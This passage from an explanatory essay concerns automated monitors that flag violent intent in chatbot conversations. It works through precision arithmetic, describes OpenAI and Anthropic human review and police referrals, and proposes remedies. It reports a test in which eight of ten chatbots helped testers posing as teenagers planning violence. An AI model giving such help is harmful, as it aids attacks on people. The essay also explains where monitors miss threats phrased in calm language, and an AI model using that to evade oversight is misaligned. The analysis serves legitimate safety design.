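An F1 of 0.84 on a test with many harmful requests is a poor guide to how a monitor would perform on ordinary conversations, where harmful intent is rare. In a hypothetical million conversations, 100 involve someone who means harm. Of these people, 60 speak openly about it and 40 use innocuous language. Another 20,000 conversations are harmless but contain violent language in jokes, crime novels or questions about the news.

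Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the people who speak openly and 30 percent of those who speak plainly. It finds 54 + 12 = 66 of the 100. The share of its flags that are correct, its precision, depends on how many of the 20,000 harmless conversations it misreads:

| | Misreads 5 percent | Misreads 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 66 | 66 |
| Real cases missed | 34 | 34 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 200 |
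| Precision | 66 / 1,066 = 6 percent | 66 / 266 = 25 percent |

When the monitor interprets jokes, quotations and fiction more accurately, it is about four times as precise but doesn't catch anyone new. Even then, three of every four people it flags have done nothing wrong.

The table assumes that the monitor never flags a harmless conversation that contains no violent words. To catch more of the 40 people who speak plainly, it would have to start flagging conversations without such words, and 979,900 of those are harmless. Flagging 0.1 percent of these harmless conversations would add 980 false alarms. If this let the monitor catch 90 percent of the plain speakers instead of 30 percent, it would find 90 of the 100 people, but false alarms would rise from 200 to 1,180 and precision would fall from 25 percent to 7 percent.

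### How companies review flagged conversations

Companies therefore have people review automatic flags before taking any serious action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag a conversation or an account. Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time. OpenAI says it does this because automated systems may not fully capture "intent or nuance".

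Reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or refer the case for a more thorough investigation. Users can appeal bans. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Its criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

OpenAI handles conversations about self-harm differently. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the chatbot directs people who express suicidal intent to helplines, and OpenAI does not automatically refer them to the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress after automated and human checks. However, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that these safeguards had not worked.

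Telling self-harm from harm to others requires the third inference, which is whom the hostility is directed at. "I want to make it all stop tonight" could be about the speaker's own life or a neighbor's barking dog, and misreading it could send police to someone who needed a helpline.

A case at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, shows how much can depend on inferring intent from words. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police. The man told a reporter that he had been joking, and as of early September he faced no charges.

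About six weeks later, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how Anthropic's software flagged the messages, an employee judged the threat credible, and the company informed the police. The woman now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude as a diary.

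In their explanations, neither person disputed who wrote the words or whom they were about. The man denied that he was serious. The woman's remark about a diary suggests that she didn't expect anyone to read her messages, but it doesn't show what she intended. Both also had an obvious motive to explain their words away. The available facts do not show that Anthropic misjudged either case, and a company that waits for certainty may act too late. Wilkins notes that months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI staff already knew about the shooter's chats, which had been flagged for human review.

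Outsiders can't check these judgments because Anthropic has not published its threshold for calling the police. Common Dreams reports that in the San Francisco case, the company did not give officers the transcripts, so they could not assess the threat themselves. An officer who receives only a summary has to rely on the company's answers to all four questions.

The published figures also don't include enough information to calculate the precision of these systems. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Judging that figure would require knowing how many conversations were flagged, how many of those reviewers dismissed, and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

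OpenAI is also introducing some rules that don't depend on judging intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits for users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. Because these rules don't consider intent, they can't misjudge it, but they restrict a historian as much as a would-be attacker.

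### Weighing the remedies

A question about a building's opening hours reveals little about intent by itself, but it suggests harmful intent when it follows a message about wanting to attack the people inside. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* summarizes a test of ten chatbots by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Testers posed as teenagers planning violence and asked about locations and weapons. Eight of the chatbots were typically willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused, so the earlier messages contained enough information for a chatbot to act on. The test can't show whether the other eight missed the stated plan or recognized it and helped anyway.

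More context doesn't guarantee a better interpretation. Some of the small models tested by Xiang and colleagues gained little from seeing a whole conversation, and according to CADE, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long chats. A longer record also exposes more of a person's private life to reviewers. A sensible compromise is to interpret a flagged message using the messages around it, and to read further back only if its meaning is still unclear.

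**Naming the speaker and the target.** A monitor could have to fill in a short form before giving a verdict. For the message about the mosque, the form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | the user |
| Whose threat does the message mention? | other people's |
| Does the user endorse it? | no |
| Target of the user's hostility | the people making threats |
| Evidence of a plan to act | none |

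Filling in this form would make it hard for a monitor to call a user dangerous just because the words "threatening" and "mosque" appear. The form also gives a human reviewer specific claims to check against the conversation. Ferrao and colleagues' results support the general idea, as does the fact that GPT-4 handled counter-speech better when its prompt explained use and mention. But none of these studies tested such a form on whole conversations, and the six false alarms with correctly stated intents suggest that a monitor can fill in every field correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

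**Allowing "cannot tell".** Ferrao and colleagues let annotators express uncertainty, then discarded it to train their classifiers. An overseer needs to keep it, and the earlier rule for withholding judgment then needs a separate cost for each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a speaker means harm, *M* the cost of missing a real threat, *F* the cost of reporting a harmless person to the police, and *r* the cost of a human review. If reviewers always reach the right answer, sending a case to them is the cheapest choice when

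r/M < p < 1 − r/F

The overseer should dismiss cases below this range and report the person directly in cases above it. Suppose that a review counts as a loss of 1, a false report as 50 and a missed threat as 1,000. Every case with a 0.1 to 98 percent probability of being a real threat should then go to a reviewer. "Cannot tell" would be the right answer for nearly every conversation that raises any suspicion, and direct reports would be very rare.

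The drawback is the reviewers' workload. If all 60 people who speak openly use violent words, about 0.3 percent of the 20,060 conversations with such words are real cases. That is already above the lower limit, so a monitor that couldn't tell these conversations apart should send them all to reviewers. A monitor that judged intent better could safely dismiss most of them.

**Human review.** Suppose reviewers confirm 90 percent of the real cases they see and dismiss 95 percent of the false alarms. With the monitor that misreads 5 percent of the violent-sounding conversations, they would read 1,066 conversations and confirm about 59 real cases and 50 false ones, which raises precision from 6 to 54 percent. With the monitor that misreads 1 percent, they would read 266 conversations and confirm the same 59 real cases but only 10 false ones, for a precision of 86 percent.

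Real reviewers may do worse. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on hard requests, even without time pressure. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. A tired reviewer with hundreds of flags, nearly all false, may also start dismissing them by habit.

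Reviewers who see only flagged conversations can't correct the monitor's misses. In the example, the more than 999,000 unflagged conversations include 34 from people who mean harm. A random check of 10,000 unflagged conversations would find an average of about 0.34 of these, so most such checks would find none. Companies can estimate how many threats they miss only by testing the monitor on invented conversations where the speaker's intent is known, including plans in calm language, or by examining what real attackers wrote before their attacks.
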